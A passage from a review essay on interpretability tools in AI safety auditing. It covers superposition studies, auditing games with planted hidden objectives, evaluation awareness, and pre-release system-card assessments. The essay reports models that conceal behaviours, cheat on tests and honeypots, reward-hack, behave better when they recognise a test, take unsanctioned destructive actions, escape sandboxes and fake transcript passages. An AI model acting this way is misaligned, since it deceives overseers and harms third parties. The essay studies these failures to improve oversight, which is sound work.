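The two studies' experiments overlap less than their conclusions suggest. Gorton and Lewis deliberately gave their toy network only 20 dimensions for 100 features, and their ResNet-18 is small for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Capacity therefore seems scarce in both settings, and Bereska and colleagues would also expect superposition to fall there. The studies disagree most directly about the deep layers of ResNet-18, where Gorton and Lewis found lower reconstruction error and Bereska and colleagues found more effective features. But the first result comes from ImageNet and the second from CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

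The two measures could also move in opposite directions in the same network. Suppose that an ordinary network uses 100 features equally often and that each image activates ten of them. A robust version uses 200 features, but each image activates only five. The effective number of features has doubled, so Bereska and colleagues would conclude that superposition had risen. But an autoencoder limited to eight active entries will reproduce the robust network more accurately, because it no longer has to leave out two features per image, so Gorton and Lewis would conclude that superposition had fallen.

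Both measures also depend on the autoencoder. Bereska and colleagues found that a weak sparsity penalty lets the count keep growing as the dictionary grows, because the autoencoder splits single features into several. They therefore advise comparing only networks analysed with the same settings. Even the same settings may not make networks comparable if adversarial training changes the size of the activations, because that changes the penalty's effective strength. Rescaling the activations first, as Gorton and Lewis did, avoids this problem.

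The obvious next step is to calculate both measures on the same pairs of networks, across several widths and tasks. Until then, the evidence supports only the claim that adversarial training probably reduces superposition in networks with limited capacity, and may not in others. Shi and colleagues, more cautiously, accept from controlled examples that shared directions can make a network vulnerable, but consider it unresolved how common this is in deep networks.

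### Which features disappear

The reduction in superposition may be a side effect of adversarial training removing non-robust features, which leaves the network with fewer features to represent. Elimadi (2026) reaches this conclusion in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using the same toy network but making 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, by multiplying their values by 6.0 and 0.2 respectively. The weak features stood in for non-robust ones. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network ignored exactly the 70 weak features, while the ordinary network ignored none at the two sparsest levels. Some superposition remains after adversarial training because the 30 strong features still have to share 20 dimensions.

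The design made this result likely. The attack could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. With the published settings, the attack's limit is about 1 to 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack could therefore erase or fake any weak feature but only partly change a strong one. Elimadi also chose the range of sparsity in which adversarially trained networks consistently dropped more features. The experiment shows that a network stops representing features that are much weaker than the attack. In real images, non-robust features may differ from robust ones in ways other than strength.

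If the explanation is right, though, it weakens the case that robust networks are readable because they have less superposition. Ilyas and colleagues described non-robust features, which people cannot see. A network that stops using them will have fewer features, and the ones it keeps will be easier to recognise. Both effects would result from the choice of features, and the second does not depend on the first.

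This could also explain how a network might gain features and still become more readable, if people recognise the new features. Bereska and colleagues raise this possibility, along with the alternative that only networks in the scarcity regime become more readable. They had no measure of readability, so they could not decide between the two.

### A test in a language model

A second study, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), comes closer to measuring whether a robust network is easier to explain. Elimadi took two copies of GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, and continued training them on the same billion tokens of text, one in the ordinary way and the other against attacks. The attacks altered the vectors that represent words inside the model, not the words themselves.

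Elimadi compared the two copies on a task where both were right more than 99% of the time. The task was to continue sentences such as "Ana and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with the correct name, in this case "Ana". A sparse autoencoder reproduced the robust copy's activations with 2.65% less error, and 26% fewer of the autoencoder's features were active at the relevant words. These results agree with Gorton and Lewis's.

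The more useful measure was circuit size, the number of the model's 32,491 internal connections that a researcher has to keep to reproduce the behaviour. Elimadi kept the highest-ranked connections as they were and gave the others the values they would have had with the two names swapped. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right name that survives this replacement.

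| Faithfulness required | Connections needed, ordinary copy | Connections needed, robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy had no advantage for a rough explanation, but it needed an eighth as many connections for a nearly complete one. It also needed fewer connections at 90% and 95% when Elimadi varied the strength of the attacks in training or used a different collection of text.

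The ratios make the difference look larger than it is. With 4,000 connections, the ordinary copy's circuit was 90% faithful and the robust copy's was 92%. With 16,000, they were 98% and 99% faithful. Faithfulness rises so slowly in this range that a small difference in faithfulness between the copies becomes a large difference in the number of connections needed to reach the same faithfulness. The rise is also uneven, since the robust copy's circuit reached 97% with 2,000 connections and fell to 92% with 4,000.

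Robustness reduced performance on a second task, which involved choosing a later year than one in the prompt. The robust copy scored 0.442 and the ordinary copy 0.671, on a scale where 0 means no useful signal and 1 is perfect.

A circuit of 1,000 connections is far too large for a person to follow, so a smaller circuit may not mean better understanding. The same doubt applies to the autoencoder results. Elimadi cites the benchmark SAEBench, whose developers found that autoencoders with better reconstruction and sparsity were not reliably better at practical interpretability tasks. None of these studies tested whether people or automated tools could explain a robust network's behaviour more accurately or predict its mistakes more often. A direct test would be to plant the same flaw in an ordinary and a robust copy of a model and compare how often investigators find it.

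## Interpretability tools in audits of models with planted behaviours

Helping investigators find a hidden flaw is a harder test of an interpretability tool than producing recognisable features. Researchers run this test as an auditing game, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and other investigators try to find it without knowing what it is.

### One hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to aim for whatever answers a reward model scores highly, an objective called reward-model sycophancy, and not to reveal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model detected the objective. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the investigation, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the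 objective by inspecting which features were active.

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, and four teams are too few to compare tools. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replaced the human teams. A single agent won 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

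This is evidence that progress in interpretability helps with auditing, but it comes from one model with one objective. Anthropic also developed its agent on the same game, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench uses 56 models instead of one. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

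Some models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues' game. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, without further training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the demonstration-trained models on about 9%. The weaker training against confession had models imitate answers that revealed nothing. The stronger version also used real confessions as examples of what to avoid, and cut the two rates to about 2% and 1% respectively.

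The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and set of tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box:

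- **Text completion:** the model continues a raw text that has none of the usual chat formatting.
- **User sampling:** the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- **Prefilling:** the agent chooses the first words of the model's answer.

These tools did not help when the agent had to write every prompt itself, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. When Sheshadri and colleagues added an auxiliary model that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, the rates rose to 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for user sampling and 51.6% for prefilling.

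Part of this success probably comes from the way the behaviours were planted. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, with the weaker training against confession. These models may write similar documents when given raw text to continue. A model whose flaw arose in some other way might have no such documents to reproduce.

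The white-box tools included a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words they would predict if the model stopped there. Activation oracles, the third tool, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two tools steered the target model, one towards honesty and the other towards the kind of answer that begins with a confession. The five tools' average effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target.

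| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The average in the top row combines tools that performed very differently. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%, which is 11 points above chat alone. Activation oracles and steering towards confession did best of the five, but the scaffolded black-box tools still beat the white-box tools on the same models.

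### Evidence that the agent did not use

A tool can reveal the right evidence without improving the audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They found this gap by judging the tools' outputs directly, without an investigator agent, and comparing the results with the agent's success.

One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which suggested programming as the area to investigate, but the auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty produced false leads, because the models often claimed to have faults they didn't have and the agent spent its time investigating those. Agents also ignored useful tools, and never called unscaffolded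 text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

When the agent did follow up the evidence, the gain could be large. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. One version of it was trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. The agent found this version's behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features for AI governance and regulation gave the agent topics to ask about. But it succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with each of two of the scaffolded black-box tools.

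The gap may narrow with better agents, because these results depend on both the tools and the agent using them. A stronger agent might notice a relevant feature that a current one overlooks in the same list.

### Separating inside information from better questions

In an ordinary audit, it is hard to tell why a white-box tool helped. It may have revealed something that conversation could not, or it may have prompted questions that a better interviewer would have asked anyway. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and they addressed it by controlling what the model would explain about itself.

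They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. A typical question was whether to buy a car, given ten facts such as its brand, colour, price and horsepower. The rule was a decision tree that depended on between one and four of these facts. For example, a model might say yes if the car is new and costs less than $40,000. Zhong and colleagues then divided the models into three equal groups:

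- **No explanation:** they trained the model only to give the answer.
- **Faithful explanation:** they also trained it to give the true reason for its answer.
- **Misleading explanation:** they trained it to answer by the true rule but explain itself with a different rule, which shared no facts with the true one.

The auditor saw ten questions with the model's answers, plus either the model's explanations or the output of one white-box tool. The explanations came from making the model continue after "yes, because" or "no, because". GPT-5.1 wrote down a guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 new questions. The score was how often the resulting predictions matched the model's answers.

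#### A bound on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on the benefit of white-box access. Let D be the questions and answers the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new question and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which always includes X. Then:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

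The term I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If a tool's output carries 0.02 nats of this information (about 0.03 bits), it can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

The proof starts with an auditor who thinks the answer is yes with probability p, so the auditor's best guess is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. If the tool's output changes that probability to q, accuracy rises on average by at most the average of |q − p|. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits |q − p| to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Averaged over all tool outputs, that divergence equals the mutual information.

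A tool can't supply more information about the answer than the auditor is still missing, so it can add nothing if the explanation already gives the whole rule. The information it adds can't fall below zero either, because an ideal predictor would ignore a useless tool. Real auditors may not ignore it, which is how white-box tools could reduce the agent's success in AuditBench.

#### Which tools helped

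The table gives average accuracy in predicting the model's answers. Most of these averages have a margin of error of about two points.

| What the auditor had besides ten examples | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
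| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The gradient method uses the same kind of calculation as saliency maps for image classifiers. It measures how strongly the gap between "yes" and "no" responds to small changes in each part of the question. RelP (relevance patching) is a variant that modifies the backward pass through the network. When explanations were absent or misleading, these two methods added about 3 to 5 points. The other tools had no reliable benefit.

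When explanations were faithful, no white-box tool beat simply asking the model. RelP lost its advantage over the model's own explanations, but it still helped, doing 6.4 points better than the ten examples alone.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. They took each tool's importance scores for five of the facts about a car and calculated what explained the variation in them. Whether a fact was part of the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in scores for RelP, 19% for ordinary gradients and 2% for the logit lens, beyond what the fact's identity and value explained. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which fact was being scored. Its scores mostly showed that the input mentioned a brand or a colour, regardless of whether the model used that information. Joshi and colleagues used refusal to illustrate the same difference between information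 that a probe can find and information that affects the output.

Even the best tools left much of the rule unknown. When a rule depended on four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%. RelP's scores still helped identify the relevant facts, but ten examples were too few to work out the thresholds. An AI research agent tried 78 ways to improve the auditor over about 25 hours and gained only one or two points over RelP. RelP's lead was largest when examples were scarce. In the groups without faithful explanations, it led by about 10 points with only three examples.

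### Whether honest explanations replace interpretability

Pando's results suggest that honest explanation and interpretability are substitutes. A faithful explanation identifies the facts that matter, which is also most of what RelP contributes, so an auditor who has one should gain less from the other.

Zhong and colleagues didn't directly test explanations and tools together, because each auditor in their main comparison got either the explanation or a tool. The research agent started from an auditor that combined explanations with gradients, but the reported tests of its final version did not include models with faithful explanations. For those models, three of the four scores needed to apply the inequality for complements are known: 73.0% with neither, 81.8% with the explanation alone and 79.4% with RelP alone. If the gains added up, an auditor with both would score 88.2%. A lower score,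 which would make the two substitutes, seems likely because their information overlaps so much, but the bound does not guarantee it. An explanation that named the facts and a tool that revealed the thresholds could together improve the score by more than the sum of their separate gains.

AuditBench shows the opposite pattern. Among the document-trained models, white-box tools added 6.7 points when the training against confession was weak and subtracted 3.5 when it was strong. The tools therefore helped more with models that were more likely to confess, so by the inequality, openness and white-box tools are complements. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training and kept the planting method the same, so this is more than a correlation. However, the stronger training may have changed the activations as well as the answers, and steering towards confession works best on a model that can still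 confess.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in 163 medical models. An auditing agent found the race bias easiest to identify and the age bias hardest. All three white-box tools helped with race, but honesty steering made the results worse for age. When the agent had only black-box access, it did better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79).

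The difference probably comes from how complete the model's explanation is. In Pando, a faithful explanation states the reason for the answer, so little remains for a tool to find. The AuditBench models rarely disclose their planted behaviour, so the agent has to find a topic worth asking about and then get the model to display the behaviour. White-box tools help find the topic, and a less guarded model makes the suspected behaviour easier to confirm. Because the audit needs both, better tools make a less guarded model more useful, and vice versa, until the model's explanation is complete.

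Interpretability may also remain useful when models explain themselves well, because an auditor usually doesn't know whether an explanation is faithful. In Pando, misleading explanations lowered accuracy from 75.0% with examples alone to 73.1%, because the auditor believed some of them. RelP was hardly affected by what the model had learned to say, so comparing its scores with the stated reasons could help an auditor decide which explanations to trust. None of these experiments tested how much this comparison would help.

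### The same behaviour, planted differently

AuditBench's results depended heavily on the training method. Szablewski and colleagues examined this dependence more closely by using seven methods to plant three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion, in small language models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often. A habit could still be easy to detect after one kind of training and nearly undetectable after another, and the ranking of the methods by how detectable they left the habit changed with the habit and the base model.

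The habit was much harder to detect when Szablewski and colleagues had a new model learn it by imitating the outputs of a model that already had it. Activation oracles identified the habit in 16.3% of attempts on these student models, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly. The students may have been harder to read because they learned from ordinary-sounding answers instead of unusual training texts. A tool's success rate on one set of planted flaws is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on another, and whether planted flaws resemble natural ones is a separate question.

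Planting a behaviour can also damage a model and so affect the audit. Pando's released models had lost some of their general conversational ability, and their reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models from the group without explanations, using a gentler method that compares preferred and rejected answers. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. The damage may therefore explain some of the logit lens's failure in Pando, although this result is only a correlation. The damage could also make black-box methods look worse, because a model trained to output a single word may give no reason when asked.

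### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied models with no planted flaw. They looked for odd behaviour in the models' answers to mostly real user prompts and established its causes by experiment. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function that produced random numbers. Given inputs of 10 and 2, the function returned values from 2 to 11, but the model usually gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers. When an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had been relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

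Karvonen and colleagues automated this process. One AI model flags unexpected behaviour, and an agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. The measured changes provide a known answer even though nobody planted the cause.

They used these experiments to test interpretability tools. A predictor read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. Some predictors could also consult activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

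The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. Each score is the probability that the predictor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracles | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
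| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. More tool calls, longer outputs and an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to optimise the prompts did not help. Barez and colleagues cite this result when they conclude that current tools bring no clear gains to interpretability agents, so their survey is not independent evidence for it.

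The predictors used the tools, but the outputs almost never described the connection between the part of the prompt under test and the behaviour, though they almost always described both. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only three cases. When the link was missing, Opus tended to conclude that the edit wouldn't matter. This lowered its accuracy on edits that did matter from 73% to 63% and raised its accuracy on the others from 74% to 81%.

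In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video platform Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor that used them concluded that Gemma had recalled a well-known name and that changing the default would have no effect. The predictor without the tool identified where the name appeared in the prompt and answered correctly.

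Karvonen and colleagues argue that planted behaviours are easier for these tools because such behaviours often involve something out of place. If a model's activations represent submarines during an unrelated conversation, an auditor only has to notice the topic. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, along with many things that have no effect. Pando's results fit this account, since its rules also depended on facts in the prompt, and both the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder failed there too.

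The test left out gradient methods, the only white-box tools that helped in Pando. It also excluded steering and other interventions, because changing the model's internals would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. Anyone who can query the model can run the edit directly, so the test is a proxy for harder questions in audits of released models, such as whether a model recognised that it was being evaluated without saying so.

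The test also gives the predictor a hypothesis to judge, whereas an auditing game requires the auditor to find one. Interpretability might help most with finding hypotheses, as the sparse autoencoder did with AI regulation. Karvonen and colleagues are sceptical of its value when the odd behaviour is already known. They took four cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, and asked older Claude models to guess it from a description of the behaviour alone. In every case, the models named the right cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This experiment does not test whether interpretability helps to find flaws that nobody has noticed.

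Training a model to predict its own behaviour worked better than giving a predictor these interpretability tools. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on the results of experiments about itself. On new claims, it came within 0.03 of the score of Opus, a far more capable model that read the same conversations. But Llama 3.1 8B did just as well after training on the same data about Qwen. Qwen had apparently learned general facts about its behaviour, and there was no sign that it used private access to its own internals.

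## Interpretability in safety assessments before a model's release

When a leading developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a technical report on how it tested the model and what it found. Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess how likely a model is to cause serious harm. Unlike auditing games, these documents cover real products and flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic has published especially detailed accounts of using interpretability in such assessments to judge whether to trust good test results, confirm suspected misbehaviour, and find behaviour that other tests missed.

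### Models that recognise a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, did much better than earlier models on many alignment tests, but it often recognised that researchers were testing it. Its replies to them included "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Fortune, 2025). If the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, its scores would be poor evidence of how it treats real users.

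For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training. Features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. These features were also active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. To find out whether they affected its behaviour, the researchers suppressed them by steering. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

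The model's good behaviour therefore depended partly on these features. It is less certain that this behaviour depended on recognising a test, because a feature for suspicious content might also make a model wary of real fraud. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that test awareness explained most of the improvement. He pointed out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model had also improved in tests it had no way to tell from real use.

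A black-box experiment produced a similar result. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described editing a model's written reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when his team removed the passages about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such passages from another transcript. This method works only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested, so interpretability tools add most when it doesn't.

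Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 despite these findings. When it developed a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed parts of the training that it suspected of making models more aware of tests, and this partly worked. Interpretability may not have been decisive, because Sonnet 4.5's own remarks had already revealed the problem.

Anthropic has repeated the suppression experiment on later models. With Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception and important omissions slightly more than in earlier models, though the effect was still modest. In some transcripts, the model made up data or claimed to be human. According to the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

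### How much the recognition matters

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used interpretability to score whole transcripts from an automated behavioural audit. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

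cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The percentage alone can't settle that. Let p be the share of transcripts in which awareness affects a choice, and let d be how much more often the model would misbehave in those transcripts if it were unaware. Then:

misbehaviour without awareness = observed misbehaviour + p × d

Suppose that 2% of an audit's transcripts show misbehaviour and that the model is aware of being tested in 43% of all the transcripts. If that awareness prevents misbehaviour in one in ten of those transcripts, the rate without it would be 2% + 0.43 × 10% = 6.3%. If awareness only changes how the model phrases its refusals, the rate without it would still be 2%.

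Models can also behave worse when they recognise a scenario as artificial. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* cites a finding by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised this. It acted unethically more often if it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's model Muse Spark took covert actions in Apollo's tests even though it called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning tests that give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave.

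An outside researcher, peralice, measured the effect on one honeypot without access to the model's internals (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model was Claude Fable 5.2, which according to Anthropic is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The researcher added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

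| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice called these results very tentative, since they came from a couple of days' work and one environment, chosen because an earlier experiment suggested it would be telling. Telling a model that it is in a test also differs from the model working this out for itself. But the experiment did estimate a change in behaviour, which the white-box scores do not. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, although its cheating rate was close to zero in most of peralice's honeypots. Its good honeypot scores may therefore overstate its honesty elsewhere.

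### What a model represents while it misbehaves

Developers sometimes know that a model did something wrong and want to find out whether it was a mistake. Anthropic faced this question with Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April 2026. In behavioural tests, the model occasionally broke rules or took destructive actions while its written reasoning looked harmless. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card, reports that features for rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation were often active during such actions.

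*The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich* retells one case in which the model narrowed a confidence interval, but not enough to arouse suspicion. A feature for strategic manipulation was active, but the model's written reasoning mentioned neither rules nor deception. In another case, concealment features were active as the model wrote clean-up code, and a second tool described the activity as "avoiding detection".

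For that second tool, an activation verbaliser, Anthropic had trained an earlier version of the model to describe activations in words. Its descriptions can be false, so Anthropic gave more weight to ideas that recurred across many positions in the text, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the same summary. Agreement between the two tools is some evidence, but both read the same model's activations. Both may also have been describing the text rather than the model's reason for writing it, since clean-up code can look like concealment whatever the reason.

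Anthropic also ran steering experiments, using directions for emotions derived from stories about characters who felt them. Steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering towards negative ones made them rarer. This is good evidence that the emotion directions influence behaviour, but it doesn't confirm what the concealment features mean. Confirming that would require changing those features and observing whether the model concealed less.

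Even a correctly labelled feature can be misread. The Opus 4.5 system card has a section on the model's "internal conflation of roleplay with deception", so an active deception feature may sometimes mean that the model is playing a role. The same card describes how Anthropic used feature monitoring to follow up on isolated cases in which Opus 4.5 had left out concerning information, including information about Anthropic.

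Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This finding soon became more important, after the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

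AISI's researchers then replicated the exercise in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often justified an attack by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Like Anthropic's internal analysis, these results show a gap between what the model can recognise and what it does. The researchers found this gap by questioning the model and observing its behaviour. They found similar results in models from other developers.

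In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests, and did not attribute the change to an interpretability result.

### Searching for problems nobody suspected

Interpretability can also help developers choose which transcripts to read. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, produces far more transcripts than people can check. *Section 4b*, from the same outside summary, describes an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts during the training of Mythos Preview. It flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception, distress or reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) were unusually active. A flag only marks a transcript for reading, so a false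 alarm wastes some time but need not lead to a false conclusion.

Anthropic ran a more open-ended search in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, using natural-language autoencoders, the tools that failed to improve predictions in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built each autoencoder from two copies of the model under study, as they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. They trained the two copies together to reduce the reconstruction error.

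The descriptions showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. These checks matter because the training rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction, whether or not they are true. In an auditing game with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines.

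In this audit, interpretability gave people a reason to trust the behavioural tests less. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an assessment that gave an "Uncertain" rating to the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals, partly because honeypots are less informative when a model can recognise them.

An internal search can also miss serious problems. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview in agentic tools, a team that included interpretability researchers had 24 hours to run about 12 sets of tests in parallel. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the model's most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later.

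### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in behavioural testing does not establish reliability across settings. The card also covers "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how its work will be graded or rewarded. A monitor can detect this reasoning without interpretability, but only if the model writes it down. Such monitoring may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from long-term research towards tools for current safety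 work.

OpenAI did not report using interpretability when it investigated an incident in July 2026. Its agents had escaped their sandboxes during a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found that neither OpenAI's report nor a separate one by METR, an independent evaluator, contained the words "interpretability", "activation" or "mechanistic". METR had relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 7% of those it evaluated contained small passages that the agents had successfully faked. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either, which ruled out studying the model's activations afterwards.

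Google DeepMind has relied partly on a different argument. Its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a structured argument that the model was safe, claimed that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. This argument depends on tests of these abilities, so it can succeed without anyone establishing what the model's goals are, but it fails once models have them. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* tracks both abilities, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers as saying in December 2025 that most existing interpretability techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents working in complex environments.

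### Why these reports are hard to check

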